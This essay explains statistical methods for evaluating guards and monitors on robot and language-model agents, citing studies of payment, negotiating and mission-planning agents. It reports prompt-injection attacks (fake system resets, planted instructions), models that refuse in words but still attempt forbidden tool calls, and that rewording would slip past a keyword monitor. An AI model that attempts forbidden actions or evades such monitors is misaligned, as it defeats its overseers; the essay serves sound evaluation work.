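Suppose a developer's old policy succeeds in 12 of 20 runs and the new one succeeds in 14 of 20. The same arithmetic applies if a success means a run without a violation.

Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the two policies are equally good. The 26 successes then fall among the 40 runs at random, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them go to the new policy is

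$$\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{26-k}}{\binom{40}{26}}.$$

The new policy succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and the other policy in 12 of 20. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 19 points worse to 39 points better. If the policies were equally good, the 26 successes would split 13–13 in 26% of tests and differ by at least as much as 12–14 in the other 74%, so the p-value is 0.74. The new policy would have needed 19 successes to be significantly better at the usual two-sided 5% level.

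The next table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at that level. It uses a normal approximation, and Fisher's test needs somewhat more runs.

| True rates | Runs of each policy |
|---|---|
| Success 60% and 90% | 32 |
| Success 60% and 80% | 82 |
| Success 60% and 70% | 356 |
| Success 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| Violations 10% and 5% | 435 |
| Violations 2% and 1% | 2,319 |

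Twenty runs can distinguish a poor policy from an excellent one, but not a 60% rate from a 70% rate. Halving a violation rate is a large improvement in safety, though a bench test of ordinary size will not detect it if the rate is already low.

Matched runs can help. Joy gave the language-model planner and a simple scripted planner the same 75 starting conditions and faults, so that only pairs with different outcomes count as evidence. There were 15 such pairs, and the scripted planner succeeded in all of them. If each planner were equally likely to win a pair, the chance of so one-sided a result would be $2 \times (1/2)^{15}$, or 0.00006. (Joy uses an approximate version of the test and gets 0.0003.)

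However, all 15 pairs came from one fault, which corrupts the text of a plan. The scripted planner writes no such text, so the fault cannot affect it. In the other 60 pairs, the two planners always had the same outcome. The tiny p-value rules out luck as an explanation for the scripted planner's overall lead of 64% to 44%, but the lead is 20 points because Joy chose to assign 20% of the runs to that fault.

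### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer who sees 14 successes against 12 will be tempted to run a few more trials and test again, which raises the chance of a false winner. If the two policies are equally good, one planned test at the 5% level produces a false winner at most 5% of the time. If the developer instead tests at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance for normally distributed data is 14% with 5 tests, 19% with 10 and 25% with 20.

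The error grows because luck makes the lead swing back and forth as results come in. A developer who checks continually can stop during a lucky swing, before later runs cancel it, instead of accepting the lead at the end of a fixed plan. Twenty checks raise the error only to 25% because they share most of their data. Snyder and colleagues simulated this with another exact test, Barnard's, and found that its error exceeded the 5% limit when the test was repeated after each new pair of runs.

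Their own method, STEP, allows a check after every pair. It works as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer fixes the permitted chance of a false winner, say 5%, and the largest number of runs per policy, say 50.
2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 possible stopping points, which allows 0.1% for each. By the fourth pair, 0.4% is available.
3. A computer then works through the stopping points in order. At each one it calculates how likely every possible score would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for about 100 values of their shared success rate, since nobody knows the real one.
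4. It marks as many scores as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false winner within the amount available so far for every one of those success rates.
5. During the test, the developer runs both policies once, looks up the score, and either declares a winner or runs another pair. If the 50th pair brings no decision, the test ends without a winner.

To see how the allowance works, suppose none of it has gone on earlier scores. The new policy succeeds in all of the first four runs and the old one fails in all four. If both had a 50% success rate, the chance of this would be $(1/4)^4$, or 0.39%, which just fits within 0.4%. A 3–0 score after three pairs has a chance of 1.6% and does not fit within 0.3%. (For scores that fit only in part, STEP may stop at random with a small probability.)

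Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and two existing sequential tests to results they had already collected. The first three rows below come from real arms, and the rest come from simulation.

| Task | Success rates | Runs of each policy available | STEP decides after | The other tests decide after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 17 and 20 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
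| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision | no decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 | 33 and 36 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 | 125 and 192 |
| Stack a cube | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 and 417 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 32% fewer trials comes from simulation, where STEP was compared with two other sequential tests. Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs of each policy, which is 29% and 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 the other tests needed. On the real arms, all three tests stopped at nearly the same point, but any of them would have needed fewer than half the runs of a fixed 50-run plan on the towel and spill tasks. STEP's clearest advantage was in stacking cubes, where both rates were close to zero. Violation rates are often that low, so STEP may suit safety comparisons better than the towel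 and spill results suggest.

Comparing two similar policies can take hundreds of runs under any stopping rule. The carrot task remained undecided after 100 runs of each policy, and which policy was ahead changed along the way. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the true rates were 59% and 68%, even an ideal sequential test given both rates would need a maximum of about 500 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of a decision. A one-sided test with a fixed number of runs would need about 350. The sequential test would often finish before its maximum, but a developer who can't do 500 runs of each policy should know before starting that the test might need them.

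### A bound with a random draw in it

A comparison doesn't tell anyone how safe the winner is. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, put a bound on each policy separately, from a number of runs chosen in advance. Their bound is tighter than Clopper-Pearson's because it adds a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving for the rate. If all $n$ runs are free of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate becomes

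$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{1-u}\right)^{1/n} \quad \text{for } u < 0.95, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $u = 0$ this is the ordinary zero-event bound, which is 13.9% for 20 clean runs. The bound falls to 10.9% with $u = 0.5$ and 3.4% with $u = 0.9$, and its average over all values of $u$ is 9.6%. The random draw uses the part of the 5% error allowance that Clopper-Pearson leaves unused.

Randomized bounds are unsuitable for safety claims. Two laboratories with identical results would publish different bounds, and after 20 runs without a violation, one laboratory in twenty would publish an upper bound of zero. A 95% method is allowed to be wrong that often, but no regulator could accept a claim of perfect safety that came from a random number.

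Under the fixed plan from Vincent and colleagues, the developer must write down the number of runs and the way of choosing starting conditions before the first run, and may not keep adding runs until enough have gone well. STEP, from Snyder and colleagues, lets the developer stop early or continue up to a preset maximum number of runs, but raising that maximum or the error limit after seeing results would invalidate the test. Stopping early also makes the ordinary bounds on each policy's own violation rate unreliable, because the test tends to stop when the gap between the policies looks larger than it is. A developer who also needs an upper bound on the better policy's violation rate can choose the policy with STEP and then test it on a fixed number of new runs.

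Both methods require conditions to stay the same from run to run. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that breaks this requirement because the light changes as the sun sets.

### Fifty runs on one table

Keeping conditions constant makes the runs comparable but limits what we can conclude from them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often a person to supervise and reset the scene. The easiest way to do 50 runs is therefore on one table, under the same lamps, with the same few objects and one person putting them back. According to the survey, a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

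A policy's success rate can fall sharply when the objects around it change. The 80% and 28% success rates for the spill came from the same policy, first with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in its training, then with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when no other object on the table was red, and in 4 of 50 when one was. They also changed colours in five simulated tasks. New colours for a can and the floor hurt performance badly, while painting a cube blue had almost no effect. Even specialists can't reliably guess which changes matter, so a bound from one setting covers only that setting.

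The towel test had 50 runs but only five starting positions, with ten runs from each. If runs from the same position tend to end alike, with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 50 runs are worth 18. Had they been free of violations, the upper bound would be 15% instead of 5.8%.

Snyder and colleagues tried to keep the lighting steady, shuffled the order of the runs so that wear on the arm affected both sides of a comparison equally, and where possible had the results judged by someone who hadn't demonstrated the task. These steps make a comparison fairer, but they don't add new tables or objects to the test.

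Statistical tests do not expose a fault that all the runs share. In an earlier round of the carrot experiment, the software failed to pass the policies' wrist rotations to the arm correctly. One policy scored 83% and the other 61% over 150 runs each, and the STEP test would have ended in the first policy's favor after 61 runs each. With the fault corrected, the same pair scored 76% and 68% over 100 runs, and no test found a significant difference between them. The first comparison was statistically sound but was made on a faulty robot, though chance may also explain part of the change.

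How a developer spreads runs across settings can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose an arm breaks its safety limit in half of its runs in one of ten kitchens, perhaps because the worktop is shiny, and never in the other nine. Its violation rate across all ten kitchens is 5%.

| Where the 50 runs take place | Chance of seeing no violation |
|---|---|
| One kitchen | 90% |
| Ten kitchens, 5 runs in each | 36% |
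| Fifty kitchens, 1 run in each | 8% |

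## Negotiating and payment agents: a price floor, a transfer rule and 50 scenarios

A software agent needs no physical reset between runs, so its developer can easily use a new scenario for each one. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 invented customers. The agent is a language model that haggles with buyers over the price of a product. It opens at $180 and must not go below $90. The buyer will pay at most $120, and the conversation ends after ten rounds.

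A second language model plays the buyer from a written profile. Ten of the buyers make low offers and invent personal crises, ten try to get the seller's bank details, ten type commands such as a fake system reset, ten refuse to say what they want, and ten waste time. A violation is any action that takes effect and breaks a rule, such as a price below the floor, a payment outside the platform or an unauthorised refund.

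The control layer is a program that checks each action the seller proposes before it takes effect. It can approve, revise or block the action, or pass it to a higher authority. In these tests, the higher authority is a fixed rule. If the seller offers $85, the program changes the offer to $90 and the conversation continues.

### Six versions of the same 50 negotiations

Shi and colleagues ran all 50 profiles under six conditions. A valid agreement is a sale without any violation.

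| Condition | Conversations with a violation | Valid agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 47 (94%) | 3 (6%) | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 3.0 |
| Price-floor check | 21 (42%) | 25 (50%) | 3.3 |
| Reference monitor, which only blocks | 0 | 31 (62%) | 8.4 |
| Control layer without replanning | 0 | 30 (60%) | 8.5 |
| Full control layer | 0 | 47 (94%) | 3.1 |

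A price check can't detect a request for bank details. This may explain many of its 21 failures, but Shi and colleagues don't break the results down by type of buyer.

The test can't rank the safety of the three guards that had no violations. The upper bound on each one's violation rate is 5.8%. One could fail with one buyer in 20 and another with one in 10,000, and the worse guard would still have an 8% chance of no violations with 50 buyers. If one guard failed with none of the 50 buyers, another would have to fail with at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

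A bootstrap interval, which is calculated by redrawing the observed results at random many times, would hide this. If all 50 results are clean, it runs from zero to zero, as does the interval from the textbook formula. Shi and colleagues warn that such an interval does not establish that the true rate is zero.

The zeros also depend on what counts as a violation. In a later experiment, Shi and colleagues used different fixed checks, told the seller to be careless, and had a language model judge the meaning of each proposal. With only the fixed checks in place, the model found violations in 57% of conversations with hostile buyers. That rate isn't comparable with the zeros above, because the rules and the seller were different. But the experiment shows that a proposal can pass every fixed check and still break the policy, for instance by promising to send bank details without yet stating an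 account number.

### Comparing guards on the same buyers

The three guards do differ in how many sales they complete. The comparison is paired because all three faced the same 50 buyers. Some buyers are difficult for any guard, and with separate sets of buyers, one guard might get more of them by chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. If two systems' scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$ across $n$ shared scenarios, the variance of the difference between their averages is

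$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, pairing halves the variance, so half as many scenarios give the same precision. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third, but the formula gives a half.) If different scenarios are difficult for the two systems, $r$ is near zero and pairing does not improve precision.

McNemar's test is the usual paired test for yes-or-no results. As in the comparison of Joy's two robot planners, it uses only the discordant pairs, which here are the buyers with whom one guard succeeded and the other failed. If the guards are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that succeeded with each of these buyers.

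Suppose guard A completes 40 valid sales out of 50 and guard B completes 46. If they had separate buyers, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.15. If they had the same buyers, the result would depend on how the outcomes matched up:

| B succeeds, A fails | A succeeds, B fails | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the first row, B succeeds wherever A does and also wins six buyers that A loses. The probability that six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 0.03. In the second row, B again leads by six, but a 10–4 split is not unusual in 14 tosses.

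The table of six conditions lists only totals, but these limit how many buyers could have bought under one condition and not the other. The full control layer made 47 valid sales and the reference monitor made 31, a difference of 16. The full control layer failed with only three buyers, so the monitor can have succeeded where it failed at most three times. The split is therefore between 16–0 and 19–3 in favor of the full control layer, and the p-value is below 0.001 in every case. So the full control layer completes more sales than the monitor, which only blocks.

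By the same reasoning, the test can't separate the two blocking guards, with 31 and 30 sales, whatever the split. It also doesn't show that putting the rules in the prompt made the seller worse. The two extra violations mean a split of 2–0 or 3–1, which gives a p-value of 0.5 or 0.63.

### Why 500 actions are not 500 trials

In a separate run with one of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the unguarded seller committed 205 violations across 44 of the 50 conversations. Those 44 averaged 4.7 violations each, and the average conversation lasted 5.4 rounds, so a seller that committed one violation apparently tended to commit more.

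The buyer profile is therefore the unit of sampling. All the actions in one conversation share the same buyer and history, and the platform needs an estimate of how the seller will treat new buyers. Counting conversations with at least one violation also removes the need to decide which repeated violations to merge, a decision the robot monitor required.

The correction for clustering, which reduced the 50 towel-folding runs to the equivalent of 18, follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of 50 conversations contains $m = 10$ actions, each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes in the same conversation have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the conversation's total is

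$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The second term on the left comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different actions. If the actions were independent, the variance would be only $m\sigma^2$, so clustering multiplies it by $1+(m-1)\rho$, a factor statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the 500 actions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative. The last column is a rough upper bound on the violation rate per action.

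| Correlation within a conversation | Effective sample size | Upper bound if all 500 actions are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 179 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 61 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

If no violations were recorded, we can't tell which row applies, because $\rho$ can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. Without other evidence, the safe choice is the last row, which treats the 500 actions as 50 trials.

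Clustering in real tests varies widely. Miller examined a mathematics test that puts each problem in several languages, forming clusters of ten. Accounting for the clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 within clusters, so 500 answers would give about as much information as 140 independent ones. Even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, yet it nearly doubled the number of questions needed.

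A bootstrap can also account for clusters. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, redraws whole clusters instead of individual answers. In the negotiations, each buyer is a cluster, so the bootstrap would redraw buyers.

### A transfer limit of $1,000

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested agents that can move money in a simulated bank. The rules forbid transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit.

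Yu and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each of five situations: a plain request, an ambiguous one that describes the transfer as an internal adjustment, one that requires arithmetic, a claim of authority and an emergency. They ran each prompt on two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only write. In the "Soft World", it had a transfer tool and forbidden transfers went through, while in the "Hard World" the software blocked them. The 250 prompts produced 1,500 runs, which they count as 1,500 scenarios.

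Their main measure counts a run as a violation if the agent attempts or completes a forbidden transfer. The table compares their published margins of error for Llama with those from the textbook formula, which is accurate enough at these rates to check them.

| Situation | Violation rate | Published margin | Margin for 50 runs | Margin for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | ±8.8 | ±13.4 | ±9.5 |
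| Ambiguity | 85% | ±6.4 | ±9.9 | ±7.0 |
| Arithmetic | 82% | ±6.9 | ±10.6 | ±7.5 |
| Authority | 44% | ±9.3 | ±13.8 | ±9.7 |
| Emergency | 12% | ±4.2 | ±9.0 | ±6.4 |

The stated sample size is 50 per situation and condition, but 63% of 50 is 31.5 runs, so the rates probably combine the two worlds into 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, every published margin is too narrow, including Mistral's. Margins that narrow would require between 107 and 230 independent runs. Because the two worlds use the same prompts, the 100 runs provide little more information than 50 independent trials, so the wider margins in the fourth column are more realistic. Mistral's 0% on plain requests has no published margin, but with 50 prompts its upper bound is again 5.8%.

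The wider margins don't overturn the main result, because an 82% violation rate is high with either margin. But the contrast with text-only runs is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, while the results show Mistral giving unsafe advice in 2% to 18% of runs in three of the five situations.

### Running the same prompt again

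Yu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In principle, repeating a prompt then produces the same answer, as in Joy's repeated simulations, so running 50 prompts ten times still gives only 50 trials.

In practice the copies can differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and that batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. Repeated runs reveal this noise in the server's response to one prompt but provide no evidence about other prompts.

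The payment study may contain an example. For one $2,000 request, the agent proposed two $1,000 transfers in the Soft World and a single $2,000 transfer in the Hard World. The worlds should look identical to the agent until the software blocks something, so a fully deterministic agent would have started the same way in both.

A temperature of zero can also hide violations. Suppose that a seller model, at its normal temperature, has a 30% chance of answering "yes" to a forbidden request from any buyer and a 70% chance of answering "no". At temperature zero it always answers "no", so a test would find no violations, however many buyers it used. A platform running the model at its normal temperature would see violations in 30% of conversations. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the model's behaviour.

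At normal temperatures, repeats do add some information. If the chance of a violation varies evenly from 0 to 100% across buyers, then by Miller's formula, ten runs with each of 50 buyers give as much information as single runs with 125 different buyers. More repeats with the same 50 buyers can't raise this above 150.

Repeats can still produce very narrow intervals. In their later experiment, Shi and colleagues ran 45 hostile buyers three times each. They used the spread of the three overall rates to calculate a margin of about 3 percentage points around the 57%, and they state that this margin describes variation between runs on a fixed set of buyers. For new buyers, the margin would be 8 points if all 135 conversations were independent, and 14 points if all three conversations with each buyer had the same outcome.

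A simple check is to repeat the analysis with only one run of each scenario. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how the wording of a system prompt affects six models' use of forbidden tools, with three runs of every configuration. Thirteen of the 16 differences that were significant in the full data remained significant with one run per configuration, and the three that lost significance were the smallest.

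### What the agent wrote, tried and did

These studies count three different events, and each count answers its own question.

| Event counted | Question |
|---|---|
| Unsafe text | Does the model agree to the forbidden request, or explain how to do it? |
| Attempted action | Would the model break the rule if nothing stopped it? |
| Executed action | Does the whole system, including its guard, let the violation happen? |

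A safe text response is weak evidence that a model will act safely. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in ordinary chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within the same run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but still attempted the forbidden call in 211 of them (79%).

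Unsafe tool calls need to be measured per attempt as well as per request. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, at 11% of harmful requests. Its rate was low because it called a tool on only 11% of those requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

A guard can stop violations without making the agent less likely to attempt them. Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference in attempted calls between runs with and without blocking, although their test could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 percentage points. Blocking did reduce how often private data appeared in the models' answers, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

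Attempts and executions can be compared only if they are counted over the same runs. For requests that need arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, and they conclude that blocking hid nearly half of its unsafe intentions. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation. If Llama broke the rule on 41 of the 50 prompts in each world, then 82 of the 100 runs contained an attempt, and only the 41 in the Soft World, where blocking was off, went through. The gap would then exist only because the researchers had switched blocking on for half of the runs. Separate counts for the two worlds would show which explanation is right.

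When the negotiating seller ran on GPT-5.4, the control layer intercepted something in 94% of conversations, and no violation took effect. Counting would-be violations from the control layer's own log gives a prevention rate of 100%, but leaves out any attempt the layer failed to recognise. The run without the control layer gives a separate estimate of how often the seller would break the rules, with violations in 44 of 50 conversations. With two other models, the control layer intercepted something in 82% and 60% of conversations. The interception rate alone doesn't show whether those sellers misbehaved less often or the control layer recognised less of what they did.

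## A guarded mission planner: no violations in 9, 12 and 400 episodes

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, also tested an agent with and without a guard. The agent plans medical evacuations in a simulated war zone. With the guard on, they saw no violations in 9 designed attacks, 12 episodes with a language model under attack, or 400 episodes with a scripted planner. The upper limit on the violation rate falls from about 30% to 1% across these samples, but each sample tests something different.

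### Trying an action on a copy of the world

The planner chooses landing zones, requests launches and shares casualties' medical records with hospitals. It acts only by calling software tools. The rules cover where records may go, which permissions a launch needs and what a medical aircraft may carry.

A single call rarely breaks such a rule. In one of the paper's examples, the planner obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and then sends the aircraft over. Each step is lawful by itself, and the crossing is a violation only because the amended list mentions ammunition while the aircraft still carries the marking.

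The guard therefore has to judge each call together with everything that came before it:

1. The planner proposes a call, such as opening a data link to a partner's computer.
2. The guard carries out the call on a copy of the simulated world, which includes the position of every record, route and open link.
3. Three monitors check the result. One deals with places and connections, one with the order and timing of events, and one with the wording of documents.
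4. If the copy breaks a rule, the guard refuses the call, undoes the change and tells the planner which kind of rule was at stake. Otherwise it makes the change in the simulated world itself.

Opening the data link moves no record, but on the copy, a casualty's record can then reach a computer that isn't allowed to hold it, which is enough for a refusal. Each check takes about five microseconds.

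The wording monitor is much cruder than the other two. It looks for words from a fixed list, and a match only marks the call as suspicious. The guard passes suspicious calls to a human operator by default and refuses them in its strict setting.

### Nine attacks written by the guard's designers

The nine designed attacks are fixed scripts of tool calls. All nine lead to a violation without the guard, and none does with the guard in its strict setting. Each script ran both ways, so the guard prevented all nine violations.

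For 0 violations in 9 attacks, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 29.9%. This interval assumes that the nine are a random sample of attacks, but Kekatos and colleagues wrote them to test their own rules, and they acknowledge that such a suite makes the guard look better than it is. In the default setting, one of the nine attacks goes to the operator and counts as a success for the attacker, which raises the one-sided upper bound from 28.3% to 42.9%.

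The scripts are more useful for showing which parts of the guard are necessary. Any single monitor lets seven of the nine attacks through, and the best pair lets three through. A simpler guard that checks each call without using a record of earlier ones lets six through and also blocks three of nine legitimate scripts.

Another nine attacks, on a planner for supply convoys, gave identical results. Pooling the two sets would lower the upper limit of the Wilson interval to 17.6%, but Kekatos and colleagues don't pool them. The convoy attacks are deliberate copies of the medical ones in a different setting, so they add no new kinds of attack.

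### A defect that refused 33 of 33 legitimate cases

The researchers then generated 400 random scenarios for each kind of mission. They started from seven families of attack, varied the distances, deadlines, permissions and available data links, and mixed in harmless calls. Legitimate scenarios came from the same families and differed from the attacks only in the detail that decides whether a rule is broken.

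The generated scenarios exposed a mistake in how the guard looked up permissions. When the planner sent a record directly, the guard searched for a permission under the partner's name, but when the planner opened a data link, it searched under the name of the partner's security zone. No permission was filed there, so the guard refused all 33 legitimate links.

The designed attack that uses such a link never obtains permission, so the guard's search for permission correctly failed and the guard blocked the attack. Nobody noticed that the search would have failed even if the attack had obtained permission. More attacks of that kind would not have revealed this defect, because a guard that refuses too much still blocks attacks. Only legitimate cases can reveal it, and none of the nine designed ones opened a link in the way that triggers it.

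After the repair, the guard missed no attacks and refused no legitimate scenarios. The Wilson intervals are 0 to 1.8% for missed attacks and 0 to 2.0% for false refusals, which implies that about 210 of the 400 scenarios were attacks and about 190 were legitimate.

Random variation tests the guard against different distances and deadlines, but it can't invent an eighth kind of attack. If all the variants in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the 210 attacks are closer to seven trials, and seven clean trials give an upper bound of 35%. (Kekatos and colleagues also searched for ways around the guard, found some, closed them and repeated the other tests.)

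### Six of twelve against none of twelve

For the next test, the researchers replaced the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In half of the episodes, they planted an instruction meant to steer the model into a violation. They ran 12 episodes for each combination of guard and instruction.

| | Violations without the guard | Violations with the guard |
|---|---|---|
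| Planted instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| No planted instruction | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The Wilson interval for 0 of 12 runs from 0 to 24.2%, so on its own the guarded group rules out only high violation rates. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence. If the guard had no effect, the six violations under the planted instruction would fall at random among the 24 episodes, and the chance that all six land in the unguarded group would be

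$$\frac{\binom{12}{6}}{\binom{24}{6}} = \frac{924}{134{,}596} = 0.0069.$$

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives Fisher's p-value of 0.014, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The six violations happened in episodes that had no guard, so they don't show that the guard prevented 6 of 6 violations. The 12 guarded episodes were separate runs of a model that can act differently each time, and nobody knows how many of them would have ended in a violation without the guard. If the true unguarded rate is 50%, the number would usually be from 3 to 9. Subtracting the guarded count from the unguarded count can also give a negative number of prevented violations, as it would here if the guarded group had seven.

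The data support a claim about rates. The estimated violation rate fell from 50% to zero, a relative reduction of 100%. Allowing for chance in both groups, the true reduction could be as low as about 60% (a one-sided 95% bound). A claim about individual episodes would need paired data, for example from replaying the model's saved proposed calls with and without the guard. Such a replay would be valid only up to the first refusal, because the model would react to the refusal and might then propose different calls.

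The experiment supports few other conclusions. Without the planted instruction, violations occurred in 1 of 12 unguarded episodes and 0 of 12 guarded ones, which is no evidence that the guard had an effect. Among unguarded episodes, violations occurred in 6 of 12 with the planted instruction and 1 of 12 without it, but the p-value of 0.07 is not firm evidence that the instruction made the model worse. Kekatos and colleagues warn that the counts do not estimate how often attacks would succeed against larger models.

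### Episodes that fail without an error message

The 12 episodes without violations are also evidence only if the harness worked. The harness is the software that passes the language model's calls to the tools, returns the results and records what happened. While checking theirs, Kekatos and colleagues found several defects that could spoil an episode without causing an error, and corrected them before producing the reported results.

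Silent faults are especially dangerous when the hoped-for result is zero violations. If the harness drops a call to the simulator, the forbidden action never happens and the episode looks safe. If 4 of the 12 guarded episodes had failed this way, only 8 would count, and the one-sided upper bound would be 31.2% instead of 22.1%. The six violations in the unguarded group show that the harness could record a violation there, but not that it handled refusals correctly, since that group had no refusals.

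Such faults are common in commercial agents too. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bug reports about agent products. In one of its categories, 18 of 20 bugs gave no sign of an error. A simple precaution is to plant a few known violations in each group and check that the harness records them.

### Four hundred episodes with no language model

The largest sample provides the least evidence about language models because none took part. A short program did the planning. It sends each casualty's record to the hospital that can be reached fastest and doesn't take the rules about sharing records into account. If the guard refuses because of the destination, the program tries the next hospital. If a permission is missing, it requests the permission and tries again.

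This planner broke a rule in 308 of 400 episodes (77.0%) without the guard and in none of 400 with it (Wilson interval 0 to 1.0%).

That interval treats the episodes as 400 independent trials. But the planner is deterministic, and only four yes-or-no factors varied:

- whether the fastest hospital is a forbidden one
- whether any permitted hospital is reachable
- whether command has already given permission
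- whether the record contains protected medical information

Four such factors have $2^4 = 16$ combinations. If nothing else changed between episodes, there were at most 16 different episodes, each repeated 25 times on average. One run of each combination would have shown whether the guard works in all of them. The 77.0% depends on how often the researchers made each combination occur, so it isn't an estimate of how often any real planner would break the rules.

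Because the planner is predictable and the guard is the only difference between the two versions of an episode, the unguarded version shows what would have happened in the guarded one without the guard. The guard refused something in 308 episodes, the same number in which the unguarded planner broke a rule. Assuming these are the same episodes, the guard prevented all 308 violations and interfered with none of the 92 harmless episodes, a claim the language-model test could not support.

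A language model might respond to a refusal in ways the program never does, such as repeating the call, giving up, or rewording a document until it contains no word on the guard's list. Kekatos and colleagues say paraphrasing would defeat their word list.

### What the guard costs

The unguarded scripted planner delivered the medical record in every episode, while the guarded one delivered it in 85.0%. In the 60 episodes that the planner abandoned, no permitted hospital was reachable, so the only way to deliver was to break a rule. In the other 248 episodes with a refusal, the planner found a permitted way to deliver, usually after two extra tool calls and one more round of planning. The guard raised the number of deliveries that broke no rule from 92 to 340.

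The language model spent more of its effort on calls that the guard refused. The guard refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with the planted instruction and 4.6 without it. That is about 55 refused calls in 12 episodes without the instruction, yet the unguarded model had only one violation in 12 such episodes. Counting each refusal as a prevented violation would greatly overstate the guard's benefit.

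Some of those refusals may have been correct, for instance if the model requested a launch before it had clearance, and the model may have repeated a refused call several times. The paper treats the refusals as interruptions that the model can work around, and separates them from false refusals of whole legitimate scripts. Still, the guard interrupted a real model four or five times per episode, though it had refused nothing in nine legitimate scripts.

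A prevention rate should be reported with the false-refusal rate, because a guard that refuses everything prevents every violation. Attacks are rare in real use, so even a low false-refusal rate can produce more false refusals than stopped attacks. Suppose one mission in 1,000 is an attack, and the guard stops every attack but refuses 2% of legitimate missions, the top of the interval from the generated scenarios. It would then refuse about 20 legitimate missions for each attack it stopped, and its operators might well switch it off.

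In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a simulated household robot. Their monitor estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe. When that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or warns the language model that controls it.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
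| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0.68 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.52 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 0.26 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 0.25 |
| Warns the model, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.29 |

The strictest setting reduces unsafe runs by 94%, but raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halves both unsafe runs and completed tasks, so the robot does half as much work at about the same risk per task. Warning the model instead allows more unsafe runs but also far more completed tasks.

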